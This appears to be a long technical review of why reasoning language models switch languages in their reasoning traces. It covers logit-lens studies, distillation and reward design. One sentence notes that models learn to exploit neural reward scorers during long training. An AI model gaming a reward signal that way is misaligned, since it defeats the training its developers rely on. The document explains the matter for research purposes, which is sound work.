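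In all these studies of finished models, the researchers could not control the pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions in recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are in two styles of computer code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and tracked which format the models used.

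The models quickly settled on one format, not always the most common one, and largely abandoned the others. In most of the runs, they settled on the most accurate format. One small model began with 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the training questions, it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM format, which gave more correct answers.

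There were exceptions. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model settled on that format, even though TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate at the start. Its overall accuracy then fell. A larger model came to answer mostly in ordinary language, although this had been its least common format and had been less accurate than TinyGSM. A small model with the same pretraining data had settled on TinyGSM.

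If languages behave like formats, each language's share of the pretraining data poorly predicts which one reinforcement learning will strengthen. This is only an analogy, since Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues left multilingual data for future work. Languages also differ from formats in that a writer can switch languages at any word, while a solution usually keeps one format throughout.

The analogy also poses a problem for the pretraining account. A model that settles on one pattern should end up reasoning in one language, as OLMo did. But QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned mostly in Chinese on Chinese questions, with some English mixed in. Reinforcement learning could produce such traces by strengthening a pattern that was already mixed, such as Chinese technical writing that uses English terms. If so, the number of mixed documents would matter more than the total amount of English.

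### All text or mathematical text

Developers who describe their data at all usually give each language's share of all text, but its share of the mathematical text can be very different. Suppose a corpus is half Chinese and half English, and mathematics makes up 2 per cent of the Chinese text and 8 per cent of the English text. English then makes up 80 per cent of the mathematics.

The pretraining explanation depends on how much of the mathematical text was in each language, at least for models that switch while solving mathematical problems. An even split between Chinese and English across all text would not explain why models switch mainly from Chinese into English. If most of the mathematical text was in English, a model could have learned to reason better in English while still writing good Chinese on other subjects. That would also fit why models mix languages more often on science and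 mathematics questions than on humanities questions. *DeepSeek-R1* says the base model's data contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, but not which languages it was in.

Li and colleagues report results that are hard to reconcile with this version of the account. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, which they expected to appear mostly in Chinese in the pretraining data. The model did better when they asked the questions in Chinese than in English, and better still when they also blocked English tokens so that it could reason only in Chinese. Its habit of switching into English therefore lowered its accuracy on these problems. The account is consistent with this result only if the model learned the habit from mathematics in general and applied it to problems where Chinese worked better.

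For single borrowed words, the relevant quantity is how often Chinese mathematical writing contains English terms, rather than the share of mathematical text. A page of mathematics entirely in English doesn't show a model how to use English in a Chinese sentence. Wang, Li and colleagues counted mixing in general web pages, so their figures don't show how common it is in mathematical writing.

### Objections and replies

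Models with the same pretraining can mix languages at very different rates, which suggests that the pretraining data is not the main cause. Pretraining could still create a tendency to mix, which fine-tuning on readable examples suppresses and reinforcement learning stops suppressing. This would explain why the Qwen model mixed less after fine-tuning. It would not explain why QwQ-32B-Preview mixed on about five times as many Chinese problems as its base model, because ending the suppression should return a model to roughly its original rate. Something must also have strengthened the tendency, as happened to the formats that became dominant in the experiments by Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues.

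Preference tuning does not always reduce mixing, so the objection can also be overstated. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues found that models did worse on their word-level measure of language confusion after preference tuning, and the drop was large for a model whose fine-tuning and preference tuning were both in English. So the languages of the later training data also matter, and low rates of mixing after preference tuning may depend on the data chosen for it.

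Another objection is that o1 has reportedly reasoned in Persian, which makes up a small part of most web collections. The best reply is that even a small part of a huge collection is a lot of text. A language that made up one ten-thousandth of a corpus the size of DeepSeek's would have about 1.5 billion tokens, more than twice the amount of Chinese text that Wang, Li and colleagues gave their model. Random sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token, so a popular model should switch into Persian in a few of its many conversations.

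This reply works if the account is that models switch more often into the languages they learned the most of, but not if it is that they switch only into those languages.

A more serious objection is that the account is hard to refute, because developers seldom publish how much of their training data is in each language. The Open Source AI Index, a website that records what developers disclose about their models, lists DeepSeek's pretraining data as undocumented apart from its size and its two main languages. When Qwen collapses in Thai and Llama does not, a defender of the account can always suppose that Qwen was trained on less Thai. Without the real figures, the evidence for that supposition is the same collapse it is meant to explain.

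Researchers could test this account by choosing the pretraining data themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of mixed-language documents and measured the effect on a model's Chinese, while Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues tracked known formats from pretraining through reinforcement learning. A test could combine the two methods by pretraining models that differ only in how much of their mathematics data is in English, or in how many of their Chinese documents contain English, and then giving them identical reinforcement learning. If the models' traces mixed languages at the same rate and in the same direction, the account would be wrong about those models.

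## A hidden working language inside the model

The pretraining account does not explain how a model that has learned two languages uses them while it works on a problem. According to the pivot account, the model may convert a Chinese question into English, the pivot language, work on it internally in English, and convert the result back. People sometimes get better answers in a similar way, by translating a question into English before they give it to a model. On the pivot account, a trace becomes mixed when the model writes in the pivot language without converting back.

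The account consists of three claims: the middle layers work in a pivot language, the last layers convert words from that language into the language of the text, and this conversion sometimes fails during reasoning. Only the third claim would explain language mixing, and researchers have tested it least. Most of the evidence is about the middle layers of models that do not write long reasoning traces.

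### Reading a middle layer

For each token in a text, a model holds a list of several thousand numbers called a *hidden state*, and each layer adds its own result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, which gives every token *t* in the vocabulary a score *z*. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

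The hidden state has the same length after every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step early, as if a middle layer were the final one. This technique, called the *logit lens*, shows which token the model would write if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that learned mostly from English text. One of their prompts gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* and a blank for the Chinese. The right answer, 花, is a single token, and so is "flower", so the lens gives a probability for each of them at every layer. Suppose that a middle layer gives "flower" a score of 10 and 花 a score of 7, and that the terms for all other tokens add up to 3,000 (these are invented numbers). Then

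$$P(\text{flower}) = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{7} + 3000} \approx \frac{22026}{26123} \approx 0.84$$

and 花 gets only 0.04. A model that stopped at this layer would write the English word, although the prompt contains no English.

Llama 2 showed this pattern on average over 353 translation prompts, and again on 139 fill-in-the-blank questions in Chinese. Neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell again, and the Chinese word became more likely near the end. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70. Wendler and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, and in translations into Estonian.

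The logit lens picks up only the part of a hidden state that lines up with tokens in the vocabulary, and in the largest Llama 2 that part was small until about layer 70. The rest can hold information about the context or for later layers to use. A more refined technique, the tuned lens, trains a converter for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the converter would learn to turn an internal "flower" into 花, which would erase the effect they were looking for.

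The tokenizer also affects the result. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word rose first. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words. Some of the apparent detour through English may therefore arise because English has a single token for the idea.

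### English words or shared concepts

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 hold concepts that belong to no language, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English. If so, the lens outputs "flower" because it is the nearest word to the concept, not because Llama 2 translates everything into English.

If the middle layers hold something like an English sentence, the model can switch to English when the last layers fail to translate it. If they hold concepts instead, the model has to choose a language even when it writes in English, and explaining a switch requires identifying what changed that choice.

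Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested the idea of shared concepts with *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran Llama 2 on prompts for translating the same word out of five languages, averaged the hidden states for that word, and inserted the average into a prompt for translating a different word from French to Chinese. The model produced the right Chinese word for the inserted concept, with a higher probability than when the hidden states came from a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have garbled it. Five other models, including the Chinese-English Qwen 1.5 7B, also did better with the average.

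*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues for the more literal reading. The researchers had four models write sentences in other languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words like "the" and "of" seldom did, at least in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B.

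Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the text towards a topic such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in, which should not happen if the middle layers treat all languages alike.

The two results are compatible. The experiment by Dumas and colleagues shows that languages share concepts, but an average over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian could lie closest to an English word. The steering experiment shows a bias towards English, but not that the middle layers contain English text. Together they support the view of Wendler and colleagues, at least for single words and simple topics.

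*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied the lens to longer reasoning, tracking how highly each layer ranked the correct answer to mathematics problems. The ranking changed across layers in much the same way regardless of language, and the hidden states for widely used languages were the most similar to those for English. By contrast, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes that large models rely more on separate regions for each language than on a shared one, which would explain why they answer the same question inconsistently in different languages. Such a model could write a Chinese reasoning trace without using English internally.

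### Models with more than one pivot

Llama 2 was trained mostly on English, but the models in most studies of language mixing come from Chinese developers. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the logit lens to models trained on other mixtures of languages. On fill-in-the-blank questions in Japanese, Llama 2 again favoured English in its middle layers. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mainly on Japanese, used both languages. LLM-jp-3, which was trained from the start on similar amounts of English and Japanese, used mostly Japanese. Baichuan2, a Chinese-English model, used mainly Chinese for Chinese questions.

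The pivot also changed with the task. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French *préparation* into Chinese, its middle layers favoured the Japanese word 準備 before the last layers produced the Chinese 准备. Zhong and colleagues found that models with two pivots tend to use the one more similar to the task's languages. Early layers follow the input language, and later layers follow the output language.

This weakens the simplest pivot explanation for why Chinese traces switch into English. If QwQ-32B-Preview resembles Baichuan2, its middle layers should work largely in Chinese when both the question and the trace are in Chinese, leaving little English to appear in the trace. The explanation could still hold if such a model uses English for mathematics and Chinese for everyday words. Zhong and colleagues tested common words and questions about national culture, not mathematics.

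### Inside models that reason

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between hidden layers and reasoning traces in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: R1-70B, which is based on Llama, and R1-32B and R1-14B, which are based on Qwen. They gave the models the knights-and-knaves puzzles in Arabic and Hindi. At each layer, they recorded the script of the token that the logit lens ranked first, then averaged the results over the puzzles at each difficulty level. They compared scripts rather than languages because the same token can belong to several languages.

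With Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers of R1-70B, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few. As the number of islanders grew, Latin script became more common and Devanagari less common, in the hidden layers and in the traces alike. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the two moved together across the levels, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match:

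| Puzzle language | Script | R1-70B | R1-32B | R1-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | Latin | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | Latin | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

They conclude that language mixing reflects how the models process text internally, and that the traces move towards Latin script because of an internal preference for it.

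The correlations are high but rest on only seven points, one for each level of difficulty. With seven points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation beyond ±0.75 about one time in twenty, and both figures for R1-70B in Arabic are slightly below that threshold. A correlation also doesn't measure how large the shares are. If, at three levels of difficulty, Latin script made up 80, 85 and 90 per cent of the hidden layers and 5, 10 and 15 per cent of the traces, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model had converted nearly all of its internal Latin script into Hindi.

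More importantly, the match could arise without the pivot causing anything. When a model is about to write an English word, its last layers favour that word, whatever led to the choice. If harder puzzles lead to more English for some other reason, more hidden states will come just before an English word, so the average share of Latin script will also rise. A better test would use only the points where the model goes on to write Hindi, and check whether Latin script becomes stronger in the middle layers shortly before a switch.

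The share of Latin script may also be too high. Wendler and colleagues found that the early layers of Llama 2 spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so the top-ranked token in those layers means little. If most of a model's vocabulary is in Latin letters, that token will usually be in Latin letters too. Latin script also covers French, Spanish and much computer code, so a high share does not show that the hidden layers favoured English.

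*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) reports a logit-lens study of several versions of Qwen in Korean. One version wrote more English on one set of problems than on another. On the set with more English, its last layers also gave less probability to Korean tokens, but its middle layers showed no clear difference between the sets. As far as the lens could detect, then, the middle layers did not account for the change in output. The paper cautions that the match between late layers and output does not identify a mechanism or an internal reasoning language.

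*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of the reasoning trace and concluded that, by contrast, the models began turning to Japanese in relatively shallow layers rather than just before the output. The first token may be a special case, since the opening of a trace often sets its language. The lens also could not reliably separate Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, and the paper treats its result as suggestive rather than causal.

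### Changing the hidden states

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe what the model writes. Several such experiments have changed the output language, but most used models that do not write long reasoning traces.

Dumas and colleagues ran Llama 2 on two prompts, one for translating "book" from German to Italian and the other for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 of 32, it wrote *limone*, the Italian for "lemon". At later layers, it wrote *libro*, the Italian for "book". The output language had therefore entered the hidden state before the concept did, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

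A much smaller change can also be enough. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break hidden states down into simpler features. They looked for features that were more active in one language than in five others, and added a single one of these to the hidden states of three models:

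$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the vector for the feature and α sets its strength. When the models had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language, the feature made them use the intended language 92 per cent of the time on average. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B read questions in English and was supposed to answer in Chinese. It did so for 20 per cent of the questions with an instruction alone, 82 per cent with the feature alone, and 96 per cent with both. The feature also tended to make the models add meaningless text after their translations.

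Steering worked far better in late layers than in early ones. This is consistent with the findings of Dumas and colleagues, because information about the output language can enter the hidden state early and be used by later layers to choose the words. In both experiments, a model could change its language while keeping roughly the same content. A language switch in a reasoning trace may therefore need only a small change in the part of the hidden state that determines the language.

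Schut and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when the signal for the prompt language is unclear. They took hidden states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch, and blended them in different proportions. The models stayed about as accurate as the blend would predict, but they tended to answer in English. If hard reasoning weakens the language signal, a similar tendency could cause switches into English. However, the blends were artificial, and the experiment does not show that hard reasoning weakens the signal.

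In a less controlled experiment, *NoisyCoconut* (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of models reasoning about English prompts. At some noise levels, the traces alternated between English and other languages, such as Chinese, which shows that a disturbance inside the network can cause mixing. The result does not fit a simple English pivot, under which the traces should have stayed in English despite the noise. The researchers noticed the effect while testing something else and did not trace it to a particular layer or feature.

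A direct test of the pivot account would be to weaken the bias towards English in a reasoning model's middle layers and then count the language switches in its traces. None of these experiments did this. If the switches stayed as common as before, the bias would not be their cause, no matter how closely the middle layers matched the text.

### Why the trace but not the answer

The same layers produce the reasoning trace and the final answer, so any pivot should affect both. But Wang and colleagues found that answers mostly stayed in the prompt language, so a pivot alone cannot explain the difference between trace and answer.

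The pivot account could still hold if training, which often supervises only the answer, teaches the last layers to convert into the prompt language more reliably in the answer than in the trace. The pivot would then determine which language appears when the conversion fails, but where it fails would depend on training, so the pivot account would rely on the account of rewards that ignore readability.

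Another possibility is that the conversion fails when the work is hard. The model may find it easier to keep to the prompt language in the answer, which mostly restates a result that the trace has already reached. That would also fit the finding that mixing increases with difficulty. If nouns and verbs pass through English and small grammatical words do not, as the word-by-word results from Schut and colleagues suggest, then English should appear first as single terms, like the "undefined" in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese trace. Whole English clauses need a further explanation, such as the tendency to continue in English after writing one English word.

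An English bias in the middle layers can also affect a model's output without changing its language. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, for the official language of "our country". Its middle layers favoured English, and it wrongly answered 英語 ("English"). The last layers had translated the word into Japanese correctly, but the answer still fit an English-speaking country.

### Why an English pivot would lead to Chinese

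If the pivot is English, Chinese traces should sometimes contain English, but English traces should rarely contain other languages, because the pivot and output languages are already the same. The counts by Li and colleagues fit this well, since almost all the switches they found were on Chinese problems. But an English pivot cannot explain the cases that first drew attention in January 2025, which switched from English into Chinese.

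A second pivot language could explain switches into Chinese. Models that learned a lot of Chinese may favour Chinese words in their middle layers for some tasks, as Baichuan2 did. But in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the choice of pivot followed the languages of the task, so a model answering an English question with an English trace should use English as its pivot. This pattern also doesn't easily explain why Arabic, Hindi and Thai questions often led to traces mainly in Chinese, as Lin and Jurgens found, because Chinese is not an obvious match for any of the three languages.

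If the model works in concepts that are merely closest to English, Chinese in its reasoning is less surprising, because the model can express a concept in any language it writes well. But then the pivot no longer predicts which language will appear, so something else must influence the choice, possibly later training. *Building Multilingual Bridges* compared ways of teaching models to reason in the user's language and recorded which language they used when they failed to do so. Models that learned from all the languages together consistently fell back on English. When developers added training stages one after another, the fallback language became hard to predict.

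## Mixed-language examples in fine-tuning data

According to *Building Multilingual Bridges*, the mix of fine-tuning data affects how reliably a model reasons in the language of the question. This suggests that a model may mix languages because it is imitating training examples that mixed them, or that contained reasoning in a different language from the question. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a hidden working language.

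The account predicts how much a model should mix. Suppose that a share *q* of the examples switch to English at a certain kind of point, and that the model does so with probability *p*. The average log-probability that the model gives to the examples at that point is

$$L(p) = q \log p + (1 - q) \log(1 - p)$$

which is highest when *p* = *q*. If one Chinese example in five has the English word "undefined" at such a point, training pushes the model towards using the English word one time in five. A model that only imitates should therefore mix about as much as its examples do, and in the same places.

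People hired by the developer might write examples of this kind, or another model might generate them, as in distillation. The developer might also include them unintentionally in pretraining data by collecting web pages that contain machine-written reasoning.

### Examples written by people

In the best-known version of this account, Ted Xiao suggested that o1's reasoning data came partly from firms in China. This would explain the switches only if those firms supplied written reasoning, rather than just questions or ratings, and that reasoning contained Chinese. The firms' location doesn't establish either condition. For example, a mathematician in Shanghai paid by an American company for English solutions would normally write them in English. OpenAI has not published o1's fine-tuning examples, so outsiders cannot check whether either condition was met.

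Chinese developers very probably employed Chinese speakers to write or check examples, so their models provide an indirect test of whether such annotators cause language switching. In the counts by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched languages on none of the 500 English problems, and DeepSeek-V3 switched on two. Evidently, using Chinese-speaking annotators does not always lead a model to use Chinese in its English reasoning. The test is imperfect because neither model is a reasoning model like o1 or R1, and examples written to teach long reasoning may have had different faults.

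Stock phrases are a more promising sign of copying. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview often put English phrases into Chinese traces, such as "wait a minute" before checking a result, "maybe" before trying an idea, and "Final Answer" at the end. They suggest that the model may have learned these from fine-tuning examples, or may have developed its own cues for checking its work and never learned to match them across languages. If the phrases came from examples, they should appear in the fine-tuning data at the same points in the reasoning.

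### What distilled models copy

DeepSeek-AI's distilled models are a better test, because the company trained them only by supervised fine-tuning on R1's output, without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tested three of these models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, comparing each with the same model before distillation. The table gives the entropy of the languages in the traces for both versions and for R1, the teacher.

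| Prompt language | R1 | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-14B | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.51 |
| English | 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.32 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.43 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.05 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.00 → 0.14 |
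| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.12 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.07 → 0.23 |

Average entropy rose in all three pairs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies language mixing. The Llama pair is the cleanest comparison because its starting model had already learned to follow instructions. The two Qwen models had only been pretrained, so they also had to learn to answer questions during distillation.

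The clearest exception is Qwen2.5-32B on Chinese prompts, where entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. This is consistent with imitation, because R1's entropy was 0.08, and a student that mixes languages more than its teacher should learn to mix them less. R1-14B also ended up close to R1 in most languages, including Arabic and Japanese, where its entropy fell slightly.

The other two students fit the prediction less well. R1-70B scored 0.51 for language mixing in Arabic, compared with 0.06 for R1, and all three students mixed more than R1 on average. Weaker Arabic may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason. R1 solved at least 89 per cent of the Arabic puzzles at every level of difficulty, while R1-70B solved 59 per cent of those with two islanders and 16 per cent of those with eight. R1-14B did even worse, falling from 40 to 11 per cent, yet it hardly mixed languages in Arabic.

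Wang and colleagues propose that the distillation data was mostly in English and Chinese, which taught the student models to rely on those languages even for questions in other languages. On this view, a student could learn to mix languages even if no trace in the data was mixed. It could learn from English examples to reason in English, keep its earlier tendency to reply in the user's language, and so mix English and Arabic when asked a question in Arabic. The researchers could not test this because DeepSeek-AI had not disclosed which languages the distillation data contained.

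Reasoning habits can spread to languages that the reasoning examples leave out. *Building Multilingual Bridges* fine-tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning in several languages, ordinary multilingual text and English reasoning. Across 60 languages, the model reasoned in the language of the prompt more than 95 per cent of the time, without needing reasoning examples in every language. A habit of reasoning in English can probably spread in the same way. But the experiment measured the language of whole traces, so it does not show how often a model would switch partway.

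French had the highest entropy of the six languages for R1 and for two of the three students, and it was already high for Qwen2.5-14B before distillation. Some of this may be detector error, because short lines containing names and little else are hard to assign to French or English. Such errors would affect both models in a pair, but differently if distillation changed how the model laid out its work.

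### Longer traces and shorter insertions

Li and colleagues tested two distilled models on MATH500. Neither switched languages on English problems, but both switched on more than a fifth of the Chinese ones. The last column below estimates how long the model stayed out of Chinese each time. It is calculated from the previous two columns and assumes that switches come in pairs, one out of Chinese and one back.

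| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Tokens between switches | Tokens not in Chinese | Estimated tokens per insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% | 19 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 21.2% | 1,292 | 0.24% | 6 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 23.6% | 1,129 | 0.31% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% | 5 |

A model can therefore mix languages without any reinforcement learning of its own. But Qwen2.5-32B also mixed languages, even though it had not been fine-tuned. To attribute the mixing to imitation, one has to show that distillation increased it.

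The rise from 14.8 to 21.2 per cent is weak evidence of this, because the distilled model wrote about twice as much. Its traces averaged 2,186 tokens and the starting model's 1,041, with both cut off at 4,096. If each token had kept the same chance of starting a switch, the share of mixed traces would have risen to

$$1 - (1 - 0.148)^{2186/1041} \approx 0.29$$

which is more than the share that Li and colleagues observed. The distilled model switched about half as often per token as its starting model, and a much smaller part of its text was in another language. This agrees with the puzzle results, in which the same distillation made Qwen's Chinese traces more consistent.

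Trace length is less likely to explain the entropy increases in French, Hindi and Arabic, because entropy does not rise with length alone. Longer reasoning could still change each language's share of the text, however, and Wang and colleagues report no trace lengths for these comparisons. For example, a model that drifts into English late in a trace would look more mixed if it wrote for longer.

The form of the mixing is better evidence of imitation than its frequency. The table's estimate is that Qwen2.5-32B switched out of Chinese for about 19 tokens at a time before distillation and about 6 afterwards, close to R1's 5. The distilled Llama also made short insertions. Both distilled models seem to have learned from R1 to insert a foreign word or phrase into a sentence, although they did so less often. Since these are averages, a few very long English passages in Qwen's output before distillation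 could account for part of the difference.

Li and colleagues examined another distilled model, a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Before that further training, the model mixed languages in 25 per cent of its responses to a set of English MATH500 problems. Their evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning therefore comes from a model that may have already learned to mix languages from R1.

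### Removing mixed traces from the teacher's output

If a teacher model mixes languages, a developer can discard the mixed traces before training a student. *DeepSeek-R1* describes such a filter. DeepSeek-AI removed mixed-language traces when it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1's second round of fine-tuning, and it used the same collection to train the distilled models.

The students mixed languages even after filtering, which weakens the simplest version of the imitation account. But short insertions may have escaped the filter. A filter that looks for whole sentences in another language would miss the word "undefined" in a Chinese trace, and most of the students' insertions were about that short. Alternatively, Wang and colleagues propose that the students combined what they had learned from separate English and Chinese traces. This explanation better fits the larger amounts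 of mixing in Arabic and French, since a few stray English words in Chinese examples would be unlikely to teach a model to write whole lines of English after a French question.

Because of the filter, R1's distilled models may also show less language mixing than a teacher can pass on. Li and colleagues describe R1 and its distilled models as constrained by enforced language consistency, and they used QwQ-32B-Preview for their main experiments partly because they lacked other suitable models.

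### Mixing without examples to imitate

The main objection to this explanation is that R1-Zero mixed languages although DeepSeek-AI gave it no fine-tuning examples, so imitation is not necessary for mixing. Imitation also doesn't explain how mixing began. If a model copied it from a teacher model, the teacher's mixing still needs an explanation, and the same is true of any earlier model the teacher learned from.

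The account could still hold for R1-Zero if the model saw mixed-language examples during pretraining. DeepSeek-AI found answers by OpenAI's models among its web pages, and these might have included mixed reasoning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on the reasoning model of that name, weakens this defense. The company used no synthetic data in pretraining. It filtered its web pages with a program that detects machine-written text, blocked sites that contained a lot of it, and excluded Hugging Face, where developers share datasets. It also began reinforcement learning from a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces.

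The model mixed languages anyway. Microsoft AI raised the limit on response length in steps from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training, and observed that foreign-language tokens began to appear in the traces as they grew longer. The report gives no rate, so the mixing cannot be compared with that of R1-Zero or QwQ. No detector of machine-written text catches everything, and some of the web pages date from as late as September 2025, when mixed traces from other models were already online. But any that got into the training data would have been a tiny part of the 30 trillion tokens, and they would not explain why the mixing appeared only as the responses became longer.

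Other models influenced the training by rewriting some of the problems and judging some of the answers. Neither gave the model reasoning to copy, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of the model's own responses, not of the problems.

Microsoft AI then added a language consistency reward. If *n* is the number of non-English words in a trace, the reward is

$$R_{\text{lang}} = \max(1 - 0.005\,n,\ 0)$$

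and it counts for half its value in the total. A trace with 40 non-English words loses 0.1 from the total and one with 200 or more loses 0.5. The company chose English because it dominated the training data. Its reason for adding the reward was stability rather than readability. Mixed traces coincided with spikes in the disagreement between two calculations of the same text's probability, one by the software that generates responses and the other by the software that trains the model. Such disagreements eventually made training unstable.

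A change to the sampling worked about as well against isolated foreign tokens. *Top-p sampling* draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of *p*. Microsoft AI set *p* at 0.97, which excludes the least likely tokens, making up roughly 3 per cent of the total probability, at each step. If this was enough to prevent single foreign words, many of them must have been improbable choices that came up by chance. A model that had learned from examples to write a foreign word at a particular point would give that word a higher probability, and the cut-off would often leave it in.

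Imitation could still have helped preserve language switching. When a training run failed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI collected about a million successful traces from its earlier reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a fresh model on them. Any foreign words left in those traces became examples for the new model to copy, though an earlier model had produced the first such words itself.

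## Rewards that ignore whether the reasoning can be read

MAI-Thinking-1 had no examples of language mixing to copy when foreign words first appeared in its traces, and using them did not lower its reward until Microsoft AI added a reward for English. This suggests that models also mix languages because developers reward right answers and not readable reasoning, which leaves the language of the reasoning free to change.

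An outcome-only reward puts no direct pressure on the trace. If the right answer to question *x* is *y*, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives *y*, which is a sum over every trace *z* that it could write:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

A trace's expected reward depends only on how likely the trace is to lead to the right answer. Suppose an all-Chinese trace and a half-English one each lead to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If a model switches from always writing the all-Chinese trace to always writing the half-English one, its expected reward stays at 0.7, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages the switch.

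A reward that ignores readability allows language switching but does not cause it. The same reward would also let a model put Finnish into its traces or write them entirely in capital letters, so it cannot explain why the language mixed in is usually English, or why Chinese traces contain much more English than English traces contain Chinese.

If the reward doesn't penalize English in the trace, and English makes no difference to the answer, the updates that strengthen it and those that weaken it mostly cancel out. Whatever remains should push different training runs in different directions. If many runs move towards the same language, something besides the lack of a penalty must be causing it.

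### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language consistency reward

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI deliberately left R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The company used an English template that required the model to reason before answering but did not specify a language. It also chose not to use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such scorers during long training.

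Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, its reasoning traces were hard to read and occasionally combined English and Chinese. Language mixing can therefore occur under a reward that doesn't measure it. There is no usable figure for mixing in the base model, so this result doesn't show whether training increased the mixing or left it unchanged.

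For R1, DeepSeek-AI added the language consistency reward, which is the proportion of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The company added this number directly to the other rewards. The four invented responses to the question about divisibility by 3, 4 and 5 illustrate the effect if English makes up 80 per cent of the words in the two mixed traces.

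| Response | Trace | Answer reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.18 |
| B | 80% English | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.78 |
| C | English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.78 |
| D | 80% English | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.18 |

Training still strengthens B, the mixed trace with the right answer, but less than A. The language reward has the most effect on questions that the model already answers reliably. When all four answers are right, correctness doesn't distinguish the traces, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two English traces +1 and the two mixed ones −1, however small the difference in their rewards.

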